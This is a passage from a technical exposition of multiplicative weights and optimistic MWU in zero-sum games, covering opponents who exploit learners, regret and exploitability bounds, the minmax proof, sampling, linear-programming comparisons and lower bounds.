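A best response always gains at least $v$, so the first term on the right is zero or negative. The divergence can therefore grow only when the best response gains less than $v+\eta/8$, which happens only near the equilibrium. So the divergence stays bounded, as do the differences between the rows' cumulative losses. Because the losses are rational, these differences are multiples of some fixed fraction, and a bounded range contains only finitely many such multiples, so some set of differences eventually recurs. Each round's play depends only on these differences, so from then on play repeats in a cycle.

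Over one full cycle every row loses the same total amount, so the best responder's average strategy over the cycle makes all rows equally good. Guo and colleagues show that this average is an exact equilibrium strategy, which a program can find by stopping as soon as a state repeats. In a 3×3 game where they had allowed for 500,000 rounds, the program stopped after about 420 rounds for one player's strategy and about 80 for the other's. When they replaced one entry of the matrix with $\sqrt2$, play no longer cycled. A cycle of pure moves has rational frequencies, so it cannot match an equilibrium with irrational probabilities.

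### An opponent who plans ahead

An opponent who knows the algorithm can sometimes do better than best-responding. Take a game with two rows and two columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 1 | 0 |
| Row B | 0 | 0.8 |

The row player uses MWU with $\eta=1$ for two rounds. An opponent who best-responds in each round plays Column 1 first, gaining 0.5 rather than the 0.4 from Column 2, and then plays Column 2, for a total of 1.085. An opponent who plays Column 2 first gains 0.1 less in that round, but the row player then favours Row A, so the opponent gains 0.690 from Column 1 in the second round, for a total of 1.090.

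Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, solved this planning problem for two-by-two games with rational losses in which neither player has a dominant strategy. The row player's mix depends only on the difference between its two cumulative losses, so each sequence of columns is a path through a triangular graph of possible differences, and the best plan is the longest path. They proved that the best plan is periodic except for a short stretch at the end. It has the same period as best-responding play but a different sequence of moves.

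Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, treated games of any size by first letting time run continuously. The logarithm of the total weight then falls at exactly $\eta$ times the learner's current loss. Adding this up over the whole game gives

$$\text{learner's total loss}=\frac{1}{\eta}\Bigl(\ln m-\ln\sum_i e^{-\eta T M(i,\bar Q)}\Bigr).$$

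The formula depends on the opponent's play only through the average strategy $\bar Q$, so the opponent can do as well as possible by playing one mixed strategy in every round. Some row loses at most $v$ per round against $\bar Q$, and the sum is at least as large as that row's term, so the learner's total loss is at most $Tv+\ln m/\eta$.

An opponent can come close to this limit by playing an optimal strategy against which few rows are best replies. With $k$ such rows, the opponent's gain above $Tv$ approaches $\ln(m/k)/\eta$ in a long game. The opponent makes this gain while the learner is still moving weight off the worse rows. With a thousand rows, one best reply and $\eta=0.074$, the gain is about 93. If the opponent has several optimal strategies, it should choose one with the fewest best replies. In the penalty game both dives are best replies to the kicker's equilibrium strategy, so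 $k=m$ and the gain is zero.

The kicker profits in that game only because play happens in separate rounds and the keeper reacts one round late. Assos and colleagues proved that playing in separate rounds adds at most $\eta T/8$ to the best opponent's total (rescaled from their payoff range of −1 to 1). The kicker's alternation almost reaches this amount, so no plan for the penalty game is appreciably better than best-responding. The two limits sum to $\ln m/\eta+\eta T/8$, which is MWU's regret bound.

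The opponent can gain an amount proportional to $\eta T$ in any game where the column player has an optimal strategy $Q$ with two best replies whose losses differ on some column that $Q$ uses. The opponent splits $Q$ into two mixes that average to $Q$ and alternates between them, so the learner always leans towards the row that was better in the previous round. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that this condition holds with high probability in random games, and extends both kinds of gain from MWU to other forms of follow-the-regularised-leader. The guaranteed gain in a random game is tiny, however, because its constant shrinks like $1/(mn)^6$. The paper also corrects the running time that Assos and colleagues gave for computing the best constant strategy, which grows with the length of the game.

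An opponent who best-responds in each round earns at least $Tv$, and no opponent can earn more than $Tv$ plus the learner's regret bound. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) concludes that best-responding with pure strategies comes within the regret bound of the best possible plan, even one that uses mixed strategies. Against a well-tuned MWU player with a thousand rows, planning ahead therefore adds at most 186 to what best-responding earns over 10,000 rounds, or 0.019 a round.

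A learner can still be exploited when its record of past losses contains random errors. *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, considers a learner that sees noisy cumulative losses and lowers its learning rate over time. Under the paper's conditions, an opponent who repeats one fixed strategy gains at most a constant, however long the game. An opponent who knows the update rule can still gain an amount of order $\sqrt T$ at the usual learning rate of order $1/\sqrt t$, provided that the learner's average response to the noise leaves it open to some counter-strategy.

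### Two low-regret players

Now let both players learn. The column player wants high values, so its regret is the total of its best single column minus what it actually gained. Write $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$ for the players' average strategies. The two regrets are

$$R^{\text{row}}_T=\sum_t M(P_t,Q_t)-T\min_i M(i,\bar Q),\qquad R^{\text{col}}_T=T\max_j M(\bar P,j)-\sum_t M(P_t,Q_t).$$

When we add them, the total loss cancels, because one player's loss is the other's gain. Dividing by $T$ leaves

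$$\frac{R^{\text{row}}_T+R^{\text{col}}_T}{T}=\max_j M(\bar P,j)-\min_i M(i,\bar Q)=\text{exploitability}(\bar P,\bar Q).$$

With these definitions, this result is an equality for any two sequences of strategies, though papers often state it as an inequality. For example, *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) states it as an inequality and credits the result to Freund and Schapire's 1999 article.

The three rounds of rock-paper-scissors from the first section provide a check. The row player's mixes leaned more and more towards Paper, and the column player played Rock, Rock and Paper. The row player's regret was 0.875. The column player earned 1.375 but would have earned 1.825 by playing Scissors every round against the same mixes, so its regret was 0.45. The sum of the two regrets, divided by the three rounds, is about 0.442. Computing exploitability directly gives the same number. Scissors earns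 the column player 0.608 against the row player's average strategy of (0.261, 0.478, 0.261). Paper gives the row player a loss of 0.167 against the column player's average strategy of (2/3, 1/3, 0). The difference is 0.442.

The equality applies only to average strategies. In plain MWU self-play, the current strategies can move away from the equilibrium while the averages approach it. To compute an approximate equilibrium, a program must therefore keep a running sum of each player's mixed strategies.

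With MWU's regret bound on both sides,

$$\text{exploitability}(\bar P,\bar Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}.$$

If $m=n$, this is at most $\varepsilon$ after $2\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For a game with a thousand strategies on each side and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 138,000 rounds. With 10 rows and a million columns, the number is about 137,000, almost the same as for the thousand-by-thousand game. The accuracy matters much more than the size. An exploitability of 0.1 takes about 1,400 rounds in the thousand-by-thousand game, and 0.001 takes nearly 14 million. (Optimistic MWU replaces $1/\varepsilon^2$ with $1/\varepsilon$.)

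The players also learn the value of the game, because their average loss lies between $v-R^{\text{col}}_T/T$ and $v+R^{\text{row}}_T/T$.

If the column player best-responds instead of running MWU, it never has positive regret, because in each round it gains at least as much as any fixed column would have. The exploitability of the two averages is then at most the row player's average regret, $\sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$. This reduces the number of rounds in the thousand-by-thousand game from 138,000 to 34,500. Guo and colleagues tried both methods on two 3×3 games and found that the averages approached equilibrium faster and fluctuated less when the column player best-responded, but these games are too small to show how the methods compare on large ones.

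### A proof of the minmax theorem

The same set-up gives Freund and Schapire's proof of von Neumann's theorem. One direction is easy. A player who moves second knows more than one who moves first, so $\max_Q\min_P M(P,Q)\le\min_P\max_Q M(P,Q)$. To prove the other direction, let the row player run MWU for $T$ rounds while the column player best-responds to each $P_t$, and let $\Delta_T$ be the bound on the row player's average regret. Then:

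1. $\min_P\max_Q M(P,Q)\le\max_Q M(\bar P,Q)$, because $\bar P$ is one of the strategies in the minimum.
2. $\max_Q M(\bar P,Q)=\max_Q\frac1T\sum_t M(P_t,Q)$, because the expected loss against $\bar P$ is the average of the expected losses against the $P_t$.
3. $\max_Q\frac1T\sum_t M(P_t,Q)\le\frac1T\sum_t\max_Q M(P_t,Q)$, because choosing a new best reply in each round gains at least as much as keeping one reply throughout.
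4. $\frac1T\sum_t\max_Q M(P_t,Q)=\frac1T\sum_t M(P_t,Q_t)$, because the column player did choose the best reply in each round.
5. $\frac1T\sum_t M(P_t,Q_t)\le\min_P\frac1T\sum_t M(P,Q_t)+\Delta_T$, by the regret bound.
6. $\min_P\frac1T\sum_t M(P,Q_t)=\min_P M(P,\bar Q)$, by averaging as in line 2.
7. $\min_P M(P,\bar Q)\le\max_Q\min_P M(P,Q)$, because $\bar Q$ is one of the strategies in the maximum.

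Combining the lines gives $\min_P\max_Q M(P,Q)\le\max_Q\min_P M(P,Q)+\Delta_T$ for every $T$. The min-max and max-min values do not depend on $T$, and $\Delta_T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the inequality holds without $\Delta_T$. The proof of the regret bound does not use the value of the game, so the argument is not circular.

The proof also produces the strategies $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$. Lines 2 to 7 show that $\bar P$ loses at most $v+\Delta_T$ against any opponent, and lines 1 to 6 show that $\bar Q$ gains at least $v-\Delta_T$. For this reason, Arora and colleagues describe MWU as a constructive version of linear programming duality.

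### Equilibria that use few strategies

Freund and Schapire point out that the column player in this proof can always best-respond with a pure strategy. The gain from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the gains from its columns, so at least one column does as well as the mix. If the column player chooses a pure best response every round, $\bar Q$ uses at most $T$ columns after $T$ rounds.

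Taking $T=\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ makes $\Delta_T$ equal to $\varepsilon$. For a game with a thousand rows and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 345 rounds, so some mix of at most 345 columns gains at least $v-0.1$ against every row, even if the opponent has a billion columns to choose from. The result is useful only when the game has more columns than this limit. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the limit is about 34,500, so the result doesn't help in a game with a thousand columns.

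The row player's average $\bar P$ is not sparse, since MWU gives every row a positive probability in every round. Running the process again with the roles exchanged gives the row player a sparse strategy, a mix of at most $\ln n/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rows. The two sparse strategies together have an exploitability of at most $2\varepsilon$.

Boosting depends on this sparsity. The rows are $m$ training examples, the columns are simple classifiers, and the entry is 1 if the classifier labels the example correctly. In each round, MWU puts more weight on the examples that past classifiers got wrong, and a weak learning method supplies a classifier whose weighted accuracy is at least $1/2+\gamma$. The regret bound then implies that at least a fraction $1/2+\gamma-\sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$ of the $T$ classifiers label each example correctly. Once $T$ exceeds $\ln m/(2\gamma^2)$, that fraction is more than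 half, so a majority vote labels every training example correctly. For 10,000 examples and $\gamma=0.1$, 461 classifiers are enough.

### Reading one row and one column per round

Self-play on a large matrix spends nearly all of its time averaging losses over the opponent's mix, and sampling removes this work. In each round, the program draws a row $i_t$ from $P_t$ and a column $j_t$ from $Q_t$. The row player then updates its weights with the losses $M(i,j_t)$ in the sampled column, and the column player updates with the gains $M(i_t,j)$ in the sampled row. The program reads $m+n$ entries per round instead of all $mn$. Grigoriadis and Khachiyan published a method of this kind, a randomised variant of fictitious play, in 1995.

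The players' output is now the frequencies with which they drew each strategy, $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$. Each player still sees the loss of every strategy against the opponent's actual move, so the full-information regret bound holds for each of them. The total loss no longer cancels exactly when we add the regrets, because the row player's regret contains $M(P_t,j_t)$ and the column player's contains $M(i_t,Q_t)$. What remains is

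$$\text{exploitability}(\hat P,\hat Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}+\frac1T\sum_t\bigl(M(i_t,Q_t)-M(P_t,j_t)\bigr).$$

Given the past, both terms in the last sum have expected value $M(P_t,Q_t)$, so their difference is zero on average. The difference also lies between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the last term is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)/T}$ with probability at least $1-p$. If $m=n$ and $p=1/n$, exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$ after $8\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, four times as many as without sampling.

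Each of these rounds takes far less computation. For a thousand strategies per player and $\varepsilon=0.01$, sampling takes about 553,000 rounds and reads 1.1 billion entries, while ordinary self-play performs 276 billion multiplications. In large games, sampling may not need to read the whole matrix. With 100,000 strategies per player and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it takes about 9,200 rounds and reads at most 1.8 billion of the 10 billion entries.

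### MWU and linear programming

A linear program can find the row player's optimal strategy exactly. It minimises a number $u$, where the probabilities $P(i)$ must be non-negative and add up to 1, and $\sum_i P(i)M(i,j)\le u$ must hold for every column $j$. The smallest possible $u$ is the value of the game, and the dual program gives the column player's optimal strategy.

Interior-point methods are a standard way to solve such programs. They usually need a few dozen iterations, but each requires solving a large system of linear equations, which takes on the order of $n^3$ multiplications when the matrix is dense and square. The table below assumes thirty iterations of $n^3$ multiplications each. The MWU columns use the worst-case bounds for an exploitability of 0.01.

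| Strategies per player | Entries in the matrix | Interior-point method, multiplications | MWU self-play, multiplications | Sampled MWU, entries read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^6$ | $3\times10^{10}$ | $2.8\times10^{11}$ | $1.1\times10^{9}$ |
| 10,000 | $10^8$ | $3\times10^{13}$ | $3.7\times10^{13}$ | $1.5\times10^{10}$ |
| 100,000 | $10^{10}$ | $3\times10^{16}$ | $4.6\times10^{15}$ | $1.8\times10^{11}$ |

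At this accuracy, linear programming needs less work than plain self-play for a thousand strategies and more for 100,000. Sampling needs the least in all three cases, although the count understates its running time on real hardware because it reads entries in random order. Each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies MWU's rounds by 100, while an interior-point method needs only a few more iterations. Linear programming is therefore the better choice for reaching an exploitability of $10^{-6}$ in a game with a thousand strategies.

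MWU can also use less memory. A matrix with 100,000 rows and columns takes up 80 gigabytes in double precision. A linear program solver of this kind has to store that matrix and a linear system of similar size, while a player running MWU can compute rows and columns as needed.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Low regret leads to equilibrium in a zero-sum game because the total loss cancels when we add the two players' regrets. In a general-sum game, one player's loss need not be the other's gain, so the losses need not cancel, and low regret leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of pure strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better on average by committing in advance to a single strategy while the others follow the distribution. If every player has an average regret of at most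 $\varepsilon$, the distribution of their joint play over all rounds satisfies this condition up to $\varepsilon$.

Such a distribution need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices can be correlated. Suppose two friends choose between two cafés every day. Each loses 0 if they meet at café A, 0.5 if they meet at café B and 1 if they miss each other. They alternate, both going to A one day and both to B the next, and lose 0.25 a day on average. A friend who always went to A would lose 0.5, and one who always went to B would lose 0.75, so neither has any regret. Under their average strategies, each friend goes to each café half the time. If they chose independently with these probabilities, each would lose 0.625 on average, and either could reduce that to 0.5 by always going to A, so the average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

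In the worst case, the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) proved a faster rate of $T^{-3/4}$ when all players use algorithms that give extra weight to recent rounds.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can also be a poor result for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is for both to defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player earns 0.2 a round if both defect and 0.6 if both cooperate.

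Outside zero-sum games, a learner's regret bound no longer limits what a planning opponent can win. The natural benchmark is what the opponent could earn by publicly committing to one mixed strategy and letting the learner best-respond. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) describes games in which an opponent facing an algorithm such as MWU beats this benchmark by a fixed amount in every round, which requires the learner to have at least three strategies. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best plan's. The result covers MWU and many related learners, and it holds even if the opponent may use mixed strategies and is compared only with the best sequence of pure ones.

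## Optimistic MWU and faster convergence in self-play

MWU's regret grows like $\sqrt T$ against a kicker who best-responds in every round. In self-play, the opponent follows the same rule as the player and changes its mix gradually, but plain MWU's regret can still grow like $\sqrt T$. Optimistic MWU counts the latest loss vector twice in the update, which keeps the sum of the two players' regrets below about $\ln(mn)$ for any number of rounds. The exploitability of the average strategies then falls like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

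### Two plain MWU players

In *Hedging in games*, Chen and Peng (2020) proved the negative result for games with two strategies per player. Both players run plain MWU with the same fixed learning rate $\eta$, starting from the mix (0.4, 0.6). For every large $T$ and every $\eta$, there is a game in which one player's regret reaches order $\sqrt T$ at some round between $T$ and $T+\sqrt T$. Knowing roughly how long play will last therefore does not help in choosing $\eta$.

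Their main case is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player loses 1 if the coins match and gains 1 if they differ. At equilibrium both players mix half and half, and the value is 0. To see what plain MWU does here, follow the KL divergence from the equilibrium strategy $P^*$ to the current strategy. Since $P^*$ loses exactly $v$ against every opponent in this game, the closed form gives

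$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P_t)=\eta v+\ln\sum_iP_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}\;\ge\;\eta\bigl(v-M(P_t,Q_t)\bigr).$$

The inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. By the same calculation, the change in the column player's divergence is at least $\eta(M(P_t,Q_t)-v)$. The two lower bounds sum to zero, so the sum of the two divergences never falls, and it rises whenever a player mixes between moves with different losses.

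A rough count shows how fast it rises. The players circle the equilibrium, with first one and then the other changing sides. A player takes about $1/\eta$ rounds to cross from one side to the other, and each of those rounds adds an amount of order $\eta^2$, so a crossing adds about $\eta$. When the sum of the divergences is $K$, a full lap takes about $K/\eta$ rounds. So $K$ grows by about $\eta^2/K$ a round, which makes it about $\eta\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. Chen and Peng prove a lower bound of this form, $c_0\eta\sqrt T$ with a constant $c_0$, for learning rates between $16/\sqrt T$ and 3. (With losses between −1 and 1, a rate of 3 corresponds to 6 on the scale from 0 to 1.)

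At least one player's mix is then extremely lopsided. Suppose the row player almost always shows heads. Its mix needs many rounds to recover, so it keeps at least 3/4 on heads for the next $c_0\sqrt T/8$ rounds. The column player wins on matches, so it moves steadily towards heads. It passes from 1/4 to 3/4 in at most $6/\eta$ rounds, which is shorter than that stretch. Before the crossing the row player wins at a steady rate, and after it the row player loses at least 1/4 a round. One of these two phases lasts order $\sqrt T$ rounds, so at its beginning or its end one player has lost a total of order $\sqrt T$. One of the two fixed choices, heads or tails, would have lost that player at most 0 in total, so its regret is at least as large as its loss.

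The same lemma also limits the average strategies. In matching pennies, a player's log odds (the logarithm of the probability of heads divided by that of tails) move by $2\eta$ times the imbalance in the opponent's play, added up over the rounds. Exploitability measures the same imbalances, and so

$$T\cdot\text{exploitability}(\bar P,\bar Q)=\frac{\text{distance the row player's log odds have moved}+\text{distance the column player's have moved}}{2\eta}.$$

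A player's divergence from the half-and-half mix is at most half the absolute value of its log odds. By the lemma, the exploitability of the averages is therefore at least of order $1/\sqrt T$, for learning rates at which the lemma applies and the starting mix no longer matters.

For the remaining learning rates, Chen and Peng use games that are not zero-sum. When $\eta$ is below a constant times $1/\sqrt T$, they use a game in which the column player always has the same loss and so stays at (0.4, 0.6), while the row player learns too slowly to exploit this. A zero-sum game in which one row always gives the row player a loss of 1 and the other gives no loss would work equally well. When $\eta$ is at least 3, they use a game in which both players lose 1 if they make the same choice and gain 1 otherwise. Two identical learners then switch strategies at the same time. At $\eta=3$, they end up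 alternating between playing the first strategy with probability about 93% and about 7%. Each loses about 0.74 a round, while either fixed strategy would lose almost nothing.

For zero-sum games, the result therefore leaves the question open only for very large learning rates. At any other fixed rate, a better analysis of plain MWU could not reduce the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the number of rounds to $1/\varepsilon$ for all games.

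### Counting the latest loss twice

Optimistic MWU treats the latest loss vector as a forecast of the next one and adds it to the cumulative losses:

$$P_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;e^{-\eta\,(L_t(i)+\ell_t(i))}.$$

When the next loss vector arrives, it replaces the forecast. The player then multiplies the probability of row $i$ by $e^{-\eta(2\ell_t(i)-\ell_{t-1}(i))}$ and normalises. The method stores one more vector than plain MWU and needs hardly any extra computation. Sasha Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan introduced this family of rules in 2013.

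Against an opponent who always plays Rock, the forecast is perfect. With $\eta=0.5$, optimistic MWU gives Paper probability 0.506 in the second round, compared with 0.419 for plain MWU. From then on, it uses the strategy in each round that plain MWU uses one round later, and its regret after ten rounds is about 1.89 instead of 2.26.

The forecast can also be completely wrong, as in the alternating example, where the leader loses in every round. With $\eta=0.5$, optimistic MWU puts probability 0.68 on the strategy that is about to lose, and plain MWU puts 0.56 on it. Over 1,000 rounds, optimistic MWU has a regret of about 179, compared with about 62 for plain MWU. Against an arbitrary opponent, the standard analysis of optimistic MWU gives a tuned bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln m}$, twice that of plain MWU.

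In self-play the forecast is good whenever the opponent moves slowly. The losses come from a fixed matrix, so they change only if the opponent's mix changes:

$$\ell_t(i)-\ell_{t-1}(i)=\sum_jM(i,j)\,\bigl(Q_t(j)-Q_{t-1}(j)\bigr).$$

The changes in the opponent's probabilities add up to zero, so subtracting 1/2 from every matrix entry doesn't affect how much a row's loss changes. Every entry then lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so no row's loss can change by more than half of $\|Q_t-Q_{t-1}\|_1$, the sum of the absolute changes in the column probabilities. For example, if the opponent shifts 5% of its probability from one column to another, no row's loss changes by more than 0.05.

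This argument is circular as it stands. Each player's losses are predictable if the other player moves slowly, but how fast a player moves depends on the losses it receives. In *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) explain that a proof must show that small movements keep the forecasts accurate and that the regret bound in turn limits the movements.

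### One player's bound

The proof starts from the penalised form of the update. Let $\Phi_t$ be the cumulative loss of the mix $P_t$ over the rounds before $t$, plus the entropy penalty:

$$\Phi_t=\sum_iP_t(i)\,L_{t-1}(i)+\frac1\eta\sum_iP_t(i)\ln P_t(i).$$

The player picks $P_t$ to minimise the same expression with the forecast $\ell_{t-1}$ added to $L_{t-1}$. Any other mix $P$ exceeds that minimum by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_t)/\eta$. Applying this to the next mix $P_{t+1}$ and rearranging gives

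$$\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t=M(P_t,Q_t)-\sum_i\bigl(P_t(i)-P_{t+1}(i)\bigr)\bigl(\ell_t(i)-\ell_{t-1}(i)\bigr)+\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{t+1}\|P_t).$$

Now add this up over all $T$ rounds. The first mix is uniform, so $\Phi_1=-\ln m/\eta$. After the last round no forecast is needed, so we may take $P_{T+1}$ to be the minimiser without one, and then $\Phi_{T+1}$ is at most the loss $L^*$ of the best row. Therefore

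$$R_T\le\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\sum_{t=1}^T\Bigl[\sum_i\bigl(P_t(i)-P_{t+1}(i)\bigr)\bigl(\ell_t(i)-\ell_{t-1}(i)\bigr)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{t+1}\|P_t)\Bigr].$$

The bracket contains two effects. Write $a$ for $\|P_{t+1}-P_t\|_1$ and $b$ for the largest change in any row's loss since the previous round. The first sum in the bracket is at most $ab$. The KL divergence is at least $a^2/2$, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, so the bracket is at most $ab-a^2/(2\eta)$. Since $ab\le\eta b^2+a^2/(4\eta)$, it is also at most $\eta b^2-a^2/(4\eta)$. This leaves

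$$R_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\eta\sum_{t=1}^T\max_i|\ell_t(i)-\ell_{t-1}(i)|^2-\frac1{4\eta}\sum_{t=2}^T\|P_t-P_{t-1}\|_1^2.$$

The middle term is the regret added by wrong forecasts. The last term is negative, and its magnitude grows the more the player changes its own strategy. Proofs of plain MWU's bound usually drop such a term because it does not help against an arbitrary opponent. Syrgkanis and colleagues based their 2015 analysis on inequalities of this form.

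### Cancelling one player's errors against the other's movement

The column player's inequality has the same form, with $n$ in place of $m$ and the roles of $P$ and $Q$ exchanged. The row player's forecast errors are at most half the column player's movement, so their squares are at most a quarter of its square. For the first round, take the forecast to be 1/2 for every row, which leaves the first mix uniform and the error at most 1/2. Adding the two inequalities gives

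$$R^{\text{row}}_T+R^{\text{col}}_T\le\frac{\ln m+\ln n}{\eta}+\frac\eta2+\Bigl(\frac\eta4-\frac1{4\eta}\Bigr)\sum_{t=2}^T\Bigl(\|P_t-P_{t-1}\|_1^2+\|Q_t-Q_{t-1}\|_1^2\Bigr).$$

For $\eta\le1$ the factor in front of the sum is zero or negative, so we can drop the sum from the bound. At $\eta=1$ the total regret is at most $\ln(mn)+\tfrac12$ for every $T$. The learning rate no longer depends on $T$, so the players don't need to know $T$ or use the doubling trick.

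A smaller rate also protects each player separately. The sum of the two regrets is $T$ times an exploitability and cannot be negative, so for $\eta<1$ the inequality limits how much the players can ever move. With a thousand strategies each and $\eta=1/2$, the squared movements add up to at most about 74 over an unlimited number of rounds. Putting this back into one player's inequality shows that neither player's regret ever exceeds about 23. Plain MWU's bound for 10,000 rounds is 186. (Whether the current strategies settle at an equilibrium is a separate question.)

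These guarantees hold only if both players run the rule. A player who keeps $\eta=1$ against an arbitrary opponent can have regret that grows in proportion to $T$, and in the alternating example that player loses about 0.32 more per round than a fixed strategy. The players must also see losses computed from the opponent's mixed strategy. If the program samples one column per round instead, the loss vector jumps from column to column, so the last loss vector predicts the next one poorly even when the opponent's mixed strategy hardly changes.

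### How many rounds this saves

With a thousand strategies per player, the bound on total regret for optimistic MWU is $\ln(10^6)+\tfrac12\approx14.3$. Dividing this by the number of rounds bounds the exploitability, which guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 after about 1,430 rounds, compared with about 138,000 for plain MWU. The optimistic bound is lower from round 15 on. The table compares the guarantees for a game of this size. It counts the multiplications needed to compute both players' losses and, for the sampled version of plain MWU, the matrix entries read.

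| Exploitability | Plain MWU, rounds | Optimistic MWU, rounds | Plain MWU, multiplications | Optimistic MWU, multiplications | Sampled MWU, entries read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 144 | $2.8\times10^9$ | $2.9\times10^8$ | $1.1\times10^7$ |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 1,430 | $2.8\times10^{11}$ | $2.9\times10^9$ | $1.1\times10^9$ |
| 0.001 | 13.8 million | 14,300 | $2.8\times10^{13}$ | $2.9\times10^{10}$ | $1.1\times10^{11}$ |

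This changes the comparison with linear programming. An interior-point method takes roughly $3\times10^{10}$ multiplications, ten times as many as optimistic self-play needs to reach an exploitability of 0.01. Near 0.001, the two need about the same number. Sampling still takes the least computation at 0.01 but loses that advantage by 0.001, though in larger games it keeps the advantage down to lower exploitability.

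Increasing the number of strategies per player a thousandfold, to a million, raises the optimistic bound from 14.3 to 28.1. The number of rounds needed roughly doubles, as it does for plain MWU.

### How tight the bound is

The bound of $\ln(mn)+\tfrac12$ comes from a chain of inequalities, so the algorithm might in fact do much better. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, showed that it does not. The proof uses a game with an obvious best row and an obvious best column:

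| Row player's loss | Column 1 | Every other column |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $1/2$ | $1/2-\delta$ |
| Every other row | $1/2+\delta$ | $1/2$ |

Row 1 is better than any other row by exactly $\delta$, whatever the column player does. The forecasts are perfect from the second round on, but the row player still has to move its weight off the other $m-1$ rows, at a speed set by $\eta$. As $T$ grows and $\delta$ shrinks with it, the row player's regret approaches $\ln m/\eta$ and the column player's approaches $\ln n/\eta$. At $\eta=1$ the sum of the regrets approaches $\ln(mn)$, which is within 1/2 of the upper bound. Even with a large advantage of $\delta=1/2$ and a thousand strategies each, the regrets sum to about 13.3, so the average strategies need about 1,330 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.01.

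A larger learning rate would lower the regret in this particular game. The proof of the upper bound, however, requires that $\eta$ be at most 1, or more precisely that the product of the two players' rates be at most 1. The second condition is useful when one player has many more strategies than the other. With rates $\eta$ and $\eta'$, the bound on the total becomes

$$\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\ln n}{\eta'}+\frac{\eta+\eta'}4,\qquad\eta\,\eta'\le1,$$

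and choosing $\eta=\sqrt{\ln m/\ln n}$ and $\eta'=1/\eta$ makes the first two terms add up to $2\sqrt{\ln m\ln n}$. For 10 rows and a million columns, the rates are about 0.41 and 2.4, and the bound falls from 16.6 to 12.0. For 10 rows and the $2^{100}$ plans of the 100-hand betting game, it falls from 72 to 27. Each player has to know how many strategies the other has. Tsuchiya proved this improvement with slightly better constants, and a lower bound for the algorithm with the same leading term.

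The lowest regret one player can achieve is less clear when only that player's regret matters. Tsuchiya gets an upper bound proportional to $\ln m+\ln n$ for a player who does not know $n$, and a lower bound proportional to $\ln m$ alone.

The cap on the learning rates may also be stricter than the game requires. In *Optimism Without Regularization*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) removed it by studying optimistic fictitious play, in which each player picks the single best reply to the cumulative losses with the latest vector counted twice. They proved that its total regret stays below a constant in every two-by-two zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium that uses all strategies. The constant depends on the entries of the matrix and is large when two entries are close together. In their experiments on games with 15 strategies per player, the regret also stayed constant over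 10,000 rounds, while that of ordinary fictitious play grew roughly like $\sqrt T$. If the players instead move in turn without counting the latest vector twice, fictitious play still has regret of order $\sqrt T$ in matching pennies from nearly all starting points.

### A limit for every deterministic method

Tsuchiya's game is hard for optimistic MWU at a given learning rate, but follow-the-leader has constant regret on it. Showing that no method does fundamentally better than optimistic MWU requires a hard game for each algorithm. Tsuchiya's *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (November 2026) provides one for every deterministic learning method, including those in which each player also sees the opponent's mixes and losses. If $k2^k+1$ is at most $\min\{m,n\}$, some matrix with entries between 0 and 1 makes the sum of the two regrets at least $k/6$ from round $k$ on. The largest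 such $k$ gives a lower bound of order $\ln\min\{m,n\}$. When both players have the same number of strategies, this matches optimistic MWU's upper bound up to a constant factor.

The proof builds the matrix while the algorithms are playing. It starts with 1/2 in every entry. In round $t$ the algorithms choose $P_t$ and $Q_t$, and the construction then picks a vector $v_t$ with one number per row and a vector $u_t$ with one number per column, all between −1 and 1. The vector $v_t$ must average to zero under every mix the row player has used so far, and $u_t$ must do the same for the column player's mixes. The construction adds

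$$\tfrac16\,v_t(i)\,\bigl(u_t(j)-u_{t-1}(j)\bigr)$$

to entry $(i,j)$, with $u_0(j)=1$ for every column, and shows the players their losses and gains under the updated matrix.

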